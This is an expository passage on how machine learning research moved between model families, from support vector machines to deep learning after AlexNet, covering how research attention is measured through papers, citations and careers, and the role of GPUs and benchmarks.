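# How and why machine learning research moves between kinds of models

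## Model families and how research attention is measured

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a person. Most of its researchers specialise in one kind of model, but since 2012 large numbers of them have moved from one kind to another, first to neural networks for recognising images, then to new image generators, then to large language models, and since 2025 to models that reason at length or act on their own. These moves were fast. In nine years of papers at five leading conferences, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*) found fewer than 340 papers a year with a language model among the keywords up to 2022, and 3,720 in 2025.

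Research attention also shifted between model families before 2012. *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020), which maps machine learning papers from 1987 to 2018, shows interest in neural networks falling around the time support vector machines caught on in the mid-1990s as a more efficient alternative. Neural networks later recovered, drawing interest away from support vector machines. *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (2026) traces algorithms through the full text of papers at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics. Support vector machines first appeared in ACL papers in 2000, ranked first in influence in 2004, and dropped sharply after 2015 as deep learning spread.

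### The main families

A model family is a group of models that share an architecture or a way of training. The support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. The convolutional network, the main vision model of the 2010s, is a neural network that applies the same small filters across a whole image, which helps it recognise an edge or an eye wherever one appears.

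Two of the model families, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models, generate images. In a GAN, a generator learns against a second network that is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real pictures. A diffusion model learns to remove noise, and produces a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

Most current language models use the transformer, a 2017 architecture built on attention, which lets each position in a sequence draw on information from other positions. Developers first train such a model on a very large general dataset, a step called pretraining, and then adapt it to particular tasks. A large language model (LLM) is a large pretrained model that predicts text and follows instructions in ordinary language. A vision-language model handles both images and text, often by joining an LLM to a network that encodes images. Reasoning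 models are LLMs that write out intermediate steps before answering. Agents are systems, usually built around an LLM, that work through a task over many steps by calling tools, browsing the web or running code.

Reinforcement learning fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is a way of training models, using rewards for actions or answers instead of labelled examples, and it works with many architectures. It had a large research community before LLMs arrived, and developers now use it to train LLMs. The other families also overlap, since an LLM is usually a transformer and so are some image classifiers. One paper can therefore belong to several families, so the families' paper counts do not add up to the size of the field.

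### Why a family is more than a technique

Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that swapping one algorithm for another is rarely a small matter, because a type of model is "more than just a technical apparatus". Researchers commit to a type of model and read its successes as a sign that it will do well elsewhere if they put in the work, so they choose problems on which it still does badly. In 2019, for example, deep learning was weak at causal, logical and probabilistic reasoning, and researchers were working to teach neural networks these skills even though other kinds of model often handled them better.

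Commitment to a model family also narrows the search for solutions. A deep learning researcher whose network fails can add layers, change the function between the layers, or blame a shortage of data or computing power, all without abandoning the family. Dotan and Milli compare this to how scientists defend a paradigm or a research programme, as described by the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos. The comparison is partial, since a model family is not a theory and has no obvious core hypothesis for an experiment to refute.

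Deep learning also needs large datasets, a lot of computing power, and graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that speed up the matrix multiplications on which neural networks depend. Once enough people wanted these things, companies supplied them. Facebook and Google developed the free software packages PyTorch and TensorFlow, which made networks much easier to build, and Nvidia advertised a GPU as the fastest accelerator for training deep neural networks. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, likewise treat an AI system as a combination of data, software, computing infrastructure and hardware, tied together by its design. Support vector machines need less of this. They often do better than deep learning on small datasets and gain less from extra computing power. Dotan and Milli work through only deep learning in detail, so their account may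 make model families in general look harder to leave than they are.

A model family also acquires its own workshops and conferences. The 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had at least seven workshops devoted to deep learning. By then the subject also had its own conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded in 2013. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025), ICLR became one of the three most influential machine learning conferences within a few years, alongside ICML and NeurIPS, which both date from the 1980s. The paper also points out that a change of family lowers the value of the expertise that made established researchers successful, and that learning the new methods takes time and temporarily reduces their output.

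A move between model families can be measured through conference programmes, careers, software downloads and chip purchases, which may not all change in the same year.

### Which papers to count

Research attention is the effort a field devotes to a subject. Nobody observes it directly, so researchers use a proxy, usually the number of papers.

Measuring research attention starts with choosing which papers to count. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts about 258,000 English-language AI publications in computer science for 2024. Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences accepted 14,399 papers that year, less than 6% of that number. The two sets also differ in their mix of subjects. About twice as many AI papers appear in journals as at conferences, and *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) finds that journals lean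 toward older subjects such as fuzzy logic and expert systems, while conferences lean toward robotics and deep learning. A count of all publications will therefore probably show a smaller shift between kinds of models than a count at the leading conferences.

Leading conferences are the better place to spot a new model family early, but reviewers decide which papers get in. Bao and colleagues show that the top venues gave growing priority to deep learning after 2012, at the expense of older statistical methods. Accepted papers therefore reflect reviewers' preferences as well as researchers' choices. Preprints, which Klinger and colleagues used for their study, avoid this problem because researchers post them without waiting for review. They also appear sooner. The AI Index warns that its journal and conference counts for the latest year may look low only because papers appear in a preprint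 repository before a formal venue publishes them.

Khanbayov and Kurban collected 80,814 accepted main-track papers from ACL, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the computer vision conference CVPR, for 2017 to 2025. They kept each paper's title and its authors' keywords, or the abstract where there were no keywords. A program called KeyBERT then converted each document and a set of candidate phrases into lists of numbers, and ranked the phrases by how closely they matched the document. A further step favoured variety among the chosen phrases. Finally, they applied a controlled vocabulary meant to merge variants such as "LLM" and "large language model".

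The design has gaps, most of which the two researchers acknowledge. It leaves out workshops, where new topics often appear first, and it counts every paper equally, no matter how widely read. The data start in 2017, too late to capture the move to deep learning. A count of methods will also probably miss some ACL papers that use them, because ACL authors tend to name the task ("named entity recognition") where ICML authors name the method ("reinforcement learning").

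### Raw numbers and shares

The conferences accepted about 138 papers on reinforcement learning in 2017 and about 1,202 in 2025, and the number grew every year. The total number of accepted papers grew almost as fast, from 2,445 to 19,800, so reinforcement learning's share rose only from about 5.6% to 6.1%.

A share corrects for this. If $C_{k,y}$ is the number of papers on topic $k$ in year $y$, and $N_y$ is the number of all papers in the same set that year, the share is

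$$s_{k,y} = \frac{C_{k,y}}{N_y}$$

For reinforcement learning, this gives 138 / 2,445 = 5.6% in 2017 and 1,202 / 19,800 = 6.1% in 2025. The topic grew 8.7-fold while the conferences grew 8.1-fold, so its share grew by a factor of about 1.08. At its 2017 share, reinforcement learning would have had about 1,118 papers in 2025. Of the 1,064-paper increase, about 84 papers therefore reflect a larger share of the field's attention, and the other 980 reflect the field's growth.

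Raw counts and shares are both useful. The raw count matters for judging whether a subject has enough people to sustain a workshop or a job market. A topic can also lose share without losing any researchers. Khanbayov and Kurban describe roughly this pattern at NeurIPS, where researchers kept publishing many papers on established subjects as work on LLMs overtook them. But in a field that grew by 30% a year, a raw count alone is nearly useless for judging whether researchers moved.

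Shares have their own trap, which is the choice of label. Khanbayov and Kurban report both topics in a broad and a narrow version:

| What counts as the topic | Papers in 2025 | Share of all 19,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Any keyword containing "language model" | 3,720 | 18.8% |
| The label "large language models" alone | 1,296 | 6.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with its sub-topics | 1,202 | 6.1% |
| The label "reinforcement learning" alone | 595 | 3.0% |

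Language models have about three times as many papers as reinforcement learning when both are counted as broad families, and a little over twice as many when both are counted by narrow labels. Comparing the narrow language model label with the broad reinforcement learning family would make them look nearly tied.

### How keyword counts go wrong

Word matching can produce strange results. *Vision Language Models* (Lin, 2025) matched 26,104 abstracts from CVPR, ICLR and NeurIPS against hand-written patterns for 35 subjects and for named models and methods. ALIGN, a model trained on more than a billion noisy image-text pairs from the web, ranks first every year among the models named in vision-language papers. It supposedly appears in 5.1% of the 2025 abstracts on vision-language models. The figure for CLIP is 0.2%, although Lin says CLIP commonly serves as the image encoder inside later systems.

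ALIGN's first place in 2025 is hard to believe, and probably comes from counting the verb "align". Lin's program converts all text to lower case before matching, so it can't tell the model's name from the verb, and vision-language researchers often write about aligning images with text. The count for LLaVA, which came second at 2.7%, doesn't have this problem because its name isn't also a verb.

The denominator can also be wrong. Lin lists 4,372 ICLR papers for 2023, while Khanbayov and Kurban list 1,573. The two studies agree on ICLR's 2024 count and differ by only one paper for 2025, so the 2023 gap looks like a collection error. Lin's data may include rejected submissions, which ICLR keeps public. The 2,799 extra papers are 28% of Lin's total for 2023. Lin's data also contain no NeurIPS papers for 2025. The study's main result, a rise in the share of vision-language and LLM work from 16%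 in 2023 to 40% in 2025, therefore compares two rather different sets of papers.

The surplus ICLR papers make the exact size of the increase uncertain, but the share still rose. Even if none of them concerned vision-language models or LLMs, removing them would lift the 2023 share from 16% to about 22%, and the rise to 40% would still be large. Khanbayov and Kurban's separate count at CVPR also shows an increase.

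Khanbayov and Kurban's combined ranking of conference keywords lists "large language model" first and "large language models" second, as separate topics, although their vocabulary was supposed to merge such variants. "Diffusion model" and "diffusion models" are third and fifth, with reinforcement learning fourth. This error understates the newer families. Some other distortions overstate them, such as authors relabelling older work as LLM work. Papers written by AI have also begun to inflate the totals.

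One response is to have software classify papers by meaning. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) uses an LLM to parse the text of more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences and clusters the papers into topics. An LLM is unlikely to mistake a verb for a product, but its hundred thousand judgements are much harder to audit than Lin's patterns, which anyone can read to find such a mistake.

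Better reading also does not settle how finely to divide the subject. *Paper Espresso* (2026), which follows papers that readers upvote online, gives 13,388 papers an average of three labels each, drawn from 6,673 distinct labels. It measures the spread of attention by Shannon entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the frequency of topic $i$ in a month. Entropy is high when many topics are about equally common. It stays near 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally popular topics, so by this measure attention has not narrowed. When the labels are merged into broad subjects, however, the top five cover more than 56% of the papers. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* covers a longer period with 150 topics and uses the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all topics are the same size and approaches one when a single topic accounts for everything. By that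 measure, inequality between topics fell until about 2012 and has risen since.

### Careers, citations, downloads and money

Career records can be used to distinguish researchers who changed subject from new arrivals, which paper counts alone cannot do. Bao and colleagues followed more than 5,000 scientists who were already active at the top machine learning venues in the decade before 2012. They examined 20 years of work and compared each scientist's later publications with their earlier ones. This method works well for detecting changes of subject, but it leaves out students who entered after 2012 and only ever worked on deep learning. In a field growing this fast, those students may account for much of the movement.

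Counting citations takes influence into account, and can give a very different picture from counting papers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. After dividing credit among co-authors' institutions, they counted 878 papers for Carnegie Mellon University and 64 for OpenAI, but OpenAI's papers had slightly more citations, 17,709 against 17,030. Citations take years to arrive, so they are of little use for measuring a movement that is two years old. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds a recent fall in citations and offers this lag as a possible explanation, since papers from after 2020 have not had time to collect their full number.

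Upvotes and downloads reflect new interest within days. Reinforcement learning accounts for 9.5% of papers in the *Paper Espresso* data, compared with 6.1% at the conferences, though applying the label broadly may explain part of the gap. The AI Index reports that text generation rose from 11% of downloads in 2022 to 42% in 2025 among the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. However, downloads measure use of any kind and don't distinguish a hobbyist's chatbot from a doctoral project.

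Money and computing power come closest to measuring research effort directly. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) gives the proportion of AI papers with industry funding as 0.6% in 1998 and 9% in 2022. The proportion declined after 2020, but that does not necessarily mean companies did less research. Grant data probably show a shift between kinds of models later than it happened. Bao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which grant panels marked down novel proposals, and they argue that funders follow a new paradigm more slowly than conferences do. Company spending changes faster. In *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases, the research group Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is rising fourfold a year, but this figure does not separate research from serving customers. When developers disclose nothing, Epoch estimates the computing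 power behind a model from its hardware or architecture or, failing that, from its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed public tests.

### Research that companies do not publish

Every count of papers misses a large amount of work that companies don't disclose. Epoch's hand-picked list of notable models includes 95 from 2025, of which 87 came from industry alone and one from academia alone. Developers released 80 of the 95 without the training code, and several of the largest companies no longer disclose how many parameters their models have or how much data they used. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that AI companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 on a transparency index, well below the previous year's average.

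Some of the gap comes from incomplete records. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, the open database which the AI Index also uses, and had to collect them from the company's website. Their data also lacked an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had 13,000 citations and would have raised OpenAI's citation total by almost three quarters.

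Some companies also appear to withhold research deliberately. Strauss and colleagues see signs of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, and they cite reporting that the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons. The Information reported in June 2026 that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was urging academics to publish more openly because frontier AI companies had cut back on the research they release. A drop in a company's papers on a subject can therefore mean either that its researchers lost interest or that the subject became too valuable to discuss publicly. Klinger and colleagues found that company researchers specialise in the deep learning methods that need the most data and computing power. If they still do, the missing papers are mostly about the leading model family, and counts of public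 papers understate how much research has moved toward it.

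## Image classification makes neural networks the main subject, 2012 to 2017

Before 2012, several model families competed in machine learning and none was far ahead. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the period using 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives, and keywords from 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. In the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers favoured decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, and Bayesian networks, which map how the probabilities of facts depend on one another. A person could follow how either kind of model reached its answer. Support vector machines took over in the mid-1990s because they performed well and came with mathematical guarantees. In the 2000s, they faced serious competition from a newer kind of Bayesian graphical model, which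 can become more complex as the data grow.

These families of models were about equally accurate on the small datasets and slow computers of the time, so taste could influence which one researchers chose. Pat Langley, who edited the field's first journal, thought each family became popular in turn through some mix of theoretical appeal, performance and hype.

Neural networks had remained an option, but by the early 2000s they had fallen out of favour. Researchers train them by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to adjust each connection. This was slow and not guaranteed to find the best solution, and getting a decent result took many attempts and a lot of tuning. According to Bao and colleagues, mainstream researchers considered deep networks computationally impractical and lacking in theoretical elegance.

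The methods were old. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988, and deep convolutional networks to 1982. LeCun and others had combined the two by 1989, but the methods were not widely accepted until more than twenty years later.

### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million labelled pictures, and from 2010 to 2017 its organisers held an annual contest on part of it. Each entry had to sort pictures into 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog. An entry could make five guesses per picture, and it scored a success if the right label was among them. The error rate is the proportion of test pictures on which all five guesses are wrong. In the notation of Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, it is

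$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $D_e$ is the set of test pictures, $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ is its label and $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer. In this contest $\ell$ equals 0 if the label is among the five guesses and 1 if it is not.

The best error rate in the ImageNet competition was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Nobody entered a deep network in either year. In 2012 there was one, AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, and its error rate was 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks, and in 2015 the best error rate was 3.57%.

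AlexNet contained little new theory. Koch and Peterson describe its design as nearly identical to that of LeNet, a convolutional network that LeCun built in 1989. The main difference was size. LeNet had three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and about 10,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while AlexNet had seven hidden layers and 60 million parameters. Graphics cards made it possible to train a network that large.

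Researchers reacted within a year. Koch and Peterson used a statistical method that detects when a publication rate changes, and found that the number of papers on neural networks began to rise rapidly in 2013. The number of papers on other model families held steady, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Bao and colleagues compared the leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, with about 580,000 general machine learning papers and found that the older statistical topics declined first at the two conferences.

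Deep networks had won contests before AlexNet. Dotan and Milli point out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four computer vision competitions with deep learning between May 2011 and September 2012, the last of them ten days before the ImageNet result. Neural networks had also produced promising results in speech recognition, but none of these earlier successes had nearly as much effect as AlexNet.

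ImageNet's size is probably part of the explanation. In 2010 the established contest in the field, PASCAL VOC, had 20 classes and 19,737 images, while ImageNet had 1,000 classes and 1,461,406 images. Researchers took success at that scale as a sign that the method would work on image recognition in general, and then on other subjects. But Jia Deng, lead author of the 2009 paper that introduced the database, recalled that sceptics had earlier asked why anyone would attempt thousands of kinds of object when programs could not yet recognise one properly.

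### Graphics processors

An ordinary processor, or CPU, can follow almost any set of instructions, but it works through them largely one at a time and fetches data from memory through a single narrow channel. The matrix multiplications in a deep network consist of a vast number of simple, independent calculations, and a GPU can do many of these at once. Hooker notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

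GPUs were designed for video games and film effects, not for neural networks. Hooker uses the term hardware lottery for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. For decades, the available hardware and software suited neural networks poorly. Engineers built specialised parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but many, including the Connection Machine of 1985, suited logic programming better than neural networks. Chips made for neural networks were too expensive to keep improving without a consumer market. Software was also a handicap, because students of AI learned LISP and Prolog, which handle logical rules well but neural networks badly.

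This is good evidence that hardware held neural networks back, but much weaker evidence that another family of models would have won on different chips. Hooker admits that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded with other hardware. The closest test is the capsule network, which was designed to fix known weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as trouble recognising rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on CPUs and very badly on GPUs. The hardware therefore made capsule networks harder to explore, but nobody knows whether they would have beaten convolutional networks on chips that suited them.

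Hardware also does not explain why the large movement of researchers to neural networks began in 2013. Researchers were already training these networks on GPUs in the mid-2000s, and Koch and Peterson credit Andrew Ng and his students with showing in 2007 how much faster this could be. GPUs had made the move possible several years earlier, but the field still lacked a large labelled dataset and a result that everybody would accept.

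### How a benchmark redirects a field

By 2012 researchers had been using competitions to settle arguments for 25 years. The practice began with DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, which had funded a small group of AI researchers generously and with few conditions until their results disappointed. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed that teams compete to transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The team that transcribed the most words correctly would receive the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

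Koch and Peterson recount the first contest, run in 1987 by Sears's colleague Charles Wayne. A team from Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that works out the most likely words for a stretch of sound. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and linguists had derided them as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, then won easily the next year, when five more teams took part. Counting correct words is a crude measure of understanding speech, since it ignores meaning and grammar, but the results settled the long dispute between the two approaches.

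The format spread to language processing, information retrieval and computer vision. It can redirect a field through a series of ordinary decisions. Someone chooses a task, a public dataset and a score, and that choice determines which problem people work on. DARPA made the choice itself and picked tasks with military or commercial uses. Ranking methods by score then lets funders, reviewers and newcomers compare them without understanding how any of them work. To these readers, small gains look like steady progress and a jump of ten points like a breakthrough.

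Benchmark rankings also affected researchers' careers, because a result that beat the previous best score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the main machine learning conferences. A researcher who needs such a result does best to improve the leading model slightly. Starting from another kind of model means catching up with several years of other people's improvements before there is anything to publish, while the leading model keeps getting better. Companies have a similar incentive. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was the path of least resistance, because it guaranteed at least some improvement, while trying for a real intellectual breakthrough did not.

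All this matters more because the field apparently relies on only a few datasets. A 2021 study by Koch and colleagues counted how often researchers used datasets from each of about 400 institutions. One of the researchers told AIhub that about 12 institutions had created the datasets behind half or more of all use. Many papers also used datasets made for a different task. This concentration gives a few institutions a great deal of influence over what counts as progress, and Koch and Peterson say that companies and elite universities produce most of the benchmarks in use.

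Still, benchmarks alone cannot explain why research narrowed to neural networks, because machine learning also had benchmarks throughout the 1990s and 2000s, when decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks all flourished. Koch and Peterson give two reasons for that variety. No family of models could pull far ahead on accuracy while data and computing power were scarce, and reviewers also cared about other things, such as theory and how few examples a method needed. For research to narrow, the field needed both benchmarks and one family that kept beating the others on them by a wide margin.

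Koch and Peterson's revised version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, calls this a symbiosis. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large networks excel at it. Large networks are also hard to understand, so reviewers have little to judge them by except the score. The idea is plausible and fits the timing, but it rests on the history of one field and on interviews with people recalling events whose outcome they already knew. There is also no similar field without benchmarks to compare it with.

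### Whether the contest was a neutral test

Dotan and Milli argue that the rise of deep learning changed what researchers meant by "better", so ImageNet did more than reveal the better model family. They illustrate this with two curves that plot performance against the number of training examples and cross at $n^*$ examples. Model A does better below $n^*$ and model B does better above it, so which model wins a contest depends on how many examples the contest supplies. Support vector machines and several other families generally behave like A, and deep learning behaves like B. The same holds for computing power.

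Whoever chooses the size of the dataset therefore strongly influences which method wins. Researchers could conclude from ImageNet that deep learning was simply better only if they assumed that models should compete with abundant data and computing power. Before 2012, many did not assume this. Papers often included a learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed whether a method could learn from little data. Koch and Peterson found that tables listing only accuracy have largely replaced these plots. Such tables do not show when one method needed a hundred times as much data as another.

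Attitudes to computing power also changed. Dotan and Milli cite an OpenAI analysis in which the computing power used for leading results doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards. AlexNet's makers had more or less predicted this, writing that they could improve their results just by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

Researchers quarreled openly over the new standards at NeurIPS in 2017. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht had won a prize for a 2007 paper on training support vector machines efficiently. In their speech, they recalled the "rigor police" who had kept them honest about their mathematics back then, and they compared deep learning to alchemy. LeCun was furious. He replied that sticking to methods because they had a theory, and ignoring ones that worked better, was like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know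 you dropped them elsewhere.

Other people see the ImageNet episode as a success for evidence. One is the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023). Wilson recalls a lot of stigma around deep learning, and says it took striking results on a benchmark that the community broadly understood to start changing minds. Without such benchmarks, Wilson thinks, acceptance might have taken many more years or never come at all. This is a guess, but Schmidhuber's earlier victories in less prominent contests offer some support, since they had not been enough to win acceptance. In the same interview, Wilson also complains of a herd mentality that puts too many people on the same problem.

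In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts most criticisms of benchmarks, including that they perpetuate biases, rely on poorly paid labour and give large companies an advantage. He thinks the less obvious question is why they work at all as science. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page from his department, describes a field in which researchers can try anything and the benchmark is the only check on their work. Thousands of people tuned their models to the same ImageNet pictures for years, which could easily have made the ranking meaningless.

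The evidence that Freiesleben and Zezulka collect suggests that progress on ImageNet was not specific to that dataset. One team rebuilt the ImageNet test set with new pictures, following the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. Another team applied 16 models trained on ImageNet to other image classification tasks and found almost the same ranking. Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset deliberately unlike ImageNet, and used it to train six well-known algorithms from the ImageNet years. The algorithms made gains similar to those on ImageNet.

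Error rates are far less reliable than rankings. They rise sharply after small changes to the pictures, and about a fifth of ImageNet's images could reasonably carry more than one label. The five-guess rule also gives full marks to a model that correctly guesses "miniature schnauzer" but includes "tiger" and "shovel" among its other four guesses. AlexNet's 16.4% error rate is therefore good evidence that it classified images better than its rivals, but a poor guide to how often it would fail on someone's holiday photographs.

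These findings answer the worry that ImageNet was a fluke. They don't really answer Dotan and Milli, because the checks mostly use different pictures and still assume that models have a huge number to learn from. Wilson is right that the contest gave doubters a fair reason to change their minds about what deep networks could do with a million labelled images. But whether everyone should then have judged models by how they perform with that much labelled data depends partly on what one values. Dotan and Milli note that the preference for data and computing power favours rich companies, uses more energy and encourages the collection of personal data. A hospital with 300 patient records also has little use for a method that needs a million. Still, researchers in 2012 had good reason to expect that data and computing power would keep getting cheaper, and curve B was the sensible bet for anyone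 who expected that.

### Which researchers moved, and what happened to them

The October 2026 version of the career study by Bao and colleagues shows how established researchers responded to deep learning. It covers 5,359 scientists who had at least one paper at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, and tracks their papers there up to 2022. On average, they had been publishing for more than a decade when deep learning took off.

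The study measures persistence, which is how closely a scientist's papers in a given year resemble that scientist's earlier papers. SPECTER2, an existing language model trained on scientific papers and their citations, turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and papers on related topics get similar lists. Most scientists have more old papers than new ones, and comparing sets of different sizes distorts the result, so Bao and colleagues compared random samples of equal size 1,000 times and averaged the results. The scores run from 0 to 100 and average about 41. A scientist who applies a deep network to an old problem gets a lower score than one who also keeps the old method.

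They then related persistence to two outcomes. One is output, the number of papers at the two conferences in a year. The other is citation rank, the average percentile of those papers among all papers from the same conference and year. In simplified form the model is

$$Y_{i,t} = \beta_1 P_{i,t} + \beta_2 (P_{i,t} \times \text{Post}_t) + \text{controls}_{i,t} + \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

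where $Y_{i,t}$ is the outcome for scientist $i$ in year $t$, $P_{i,t}$ is persistence, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 from 2013 onward and 0 before. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever stays constant about a scientist, such as ability, and $\gamma_t$ absorbs whatever affected everybody in a given year. What remains unexplained is $\varepsilon_{i,t}$. The controls cover the scientist's performance in the previous year and the number, standing and familiarity of co-authors. The important number is $\beta_2$, which shows how the link between persistence and the outcome changed once deep learning arrived.

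Before 2013, persistence had almost no link to citation rank. Afterwards, ten more points of persistence were associated with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. A difference of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between a typical scientist and a fairly persistent one, was associated with a drop of about 2.7 points. The effect is modest, and the full model has an $R^2$ of only 0.031, so persistence and all the controls together explain very little of why a scientist's citation rank rises or falls.

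The penalty also took years to appear. It was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and had reached about 2.8 percentile points for every ten points of persistence by 2022, the only single year in which the estimate is clearly different from zero.

Scientists whose persistence was ten points higher published about 0.23 more papers a year before 2013 and 0.28 more afterwards. Bao and colleagues suggest that those who changed direction published less because they needed time to learn new methods. Persistent scientists' papers ranked lower in citations on average, but they published enough extra papers that their total output, weighted by citation rank, was still higher.

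The size of the output effect depends on the method. One standard deviation more persistence is associated with 0.25 more papers a year if the comparison covers only the previous five years, and with 0.08 more if a topic model replaces SPECTER2. The result may also be partly circular, because a year with eight papers could look more typical of its author than a year with one, whatever the papers are about.

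#### Who changed slowly

Prolific scientists changed direction least. One additional paper in the previous year was associated with about 3.2 points more persistence. Members of larger teams, and of teams that had often worked together before, also stayed closer to their earlier work. Bao and colleagues conclude that previously successful scientists adapted more slowly, but this holds mainly for success measured in papers. Moving from the bottom of the citation ranking to the top was associated with only about 1.5 points more persistence. The estimates cover all 20 years, so they describe who tends to change direction in general, not who did so in response to deep learning.

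Some established researchers moved very early. Only 65 of the 5,359 submitted a paper to the first ICLR in 2013, yet they accounted for about 77% of the papers it accepted. Most people moved part of the way. After 2012, about 60% of the yearly scores fell between 25 and 50. Citation rank kept rising as persistence fell, so these scientists were not at the best point for citations. They were not at the best point for output either. They may have wanted some of both, or wanted to move further but found the drawbacks too great.

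The number of scientists from the group who published at ICML and NeurIPS fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, then recovered to 841 by 2022. Bao and colleagues attribute the dip to the effort of adapting. But some decline was inevitable, because the group included only people who had published before 2013, and many people publish at a leading conference only once. Those who left tended to be less prolific, less cited and more junior than those who stayed, but no more or less persistent. The proportion of first-time authors at the two conferences was not unusually high in the years just after 2013, so a sudden influx of newcomers does not seem to have pushed them out.

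#### How well the citation penalty holds up

The table shows how the citation penalty changes under different assumptions. Each figure is the change in citation rank, in percentile points, associated with ten more points of persistence after 2012. The 95% ranges that follow are calculated from the reported standard errors.

| Version of the analysis | Change in citation rank | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
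| Main analysis, ICML and NeurIPS | −1.8 | −2.8 to −0.8 |
| ICLR papers added | −1.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 |
| ICLR added, papers ranked only against others on the same topic | −1.2 | −2.2 to −0.3 |
| Scientists who left put back at their earlier level | −1.9 | −2.7 to −1.1 |
| Scientists who left counted as having no impact | +0.5 | −0.4 to +1.5 |

Ranking papers against others on the same topic tests whether persistent scientists lost citations only because their subjects went out of fashion. Fashion accounts for about a fifth of the penalty. The penalty disappears in the last row, but only under the assumption that everyone who left had no influence anywhere. Bao and colleagues reject this assumption because the leavers' earlier papers continued to be cited. They also found no sign that persistent and flexible scientists were already diverging before 2013.

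Bao and colleagues found weaker evidence for the citation penalty when they matched 926 pairs of scientists who had similar records before 2013 but differed in how much they persisted afterwards. The more persistent scientists published 0.84 more papers a year. Their citation rank was only about one point lower, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.34$). This comparison is less sensitive because it gives each scientist a single label for the whole decade, but its result means that the evidence for the penalty comes mainly from year-to-year changes within careers.

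No version of the analysis can show that moving caused the higher citation rank, because scientists chose whether to move. Those who moved furthest may have been the ones whose skills transferred best, and others might have gained nothing from the same move.

Persistence also measures how far scientists moved from their own past work in any direction, not whether they moved toward deep learning. A neural network specialist who carried on as before counts as persistent, so the measure mixes people who resisted deep learning with people who had been doing it all along. Bao and colleagues also divided scientists at the midpoint of closeness to deep learning before 2013. Those on the closer side published slightly more afterwards, with no clear difference in citations.

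The people who reviewed and cited these papers were moving toward deep learning, which makes the citations hard to interpret. A persistent scientist's papers may have ranked lower because they were weaker or because readers had adopted the standards that Dotan and Milli describe, and it is impossible to tell which from the data.

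## Image generation passes from adversarial networks to diffusion models, 2014 to 2025

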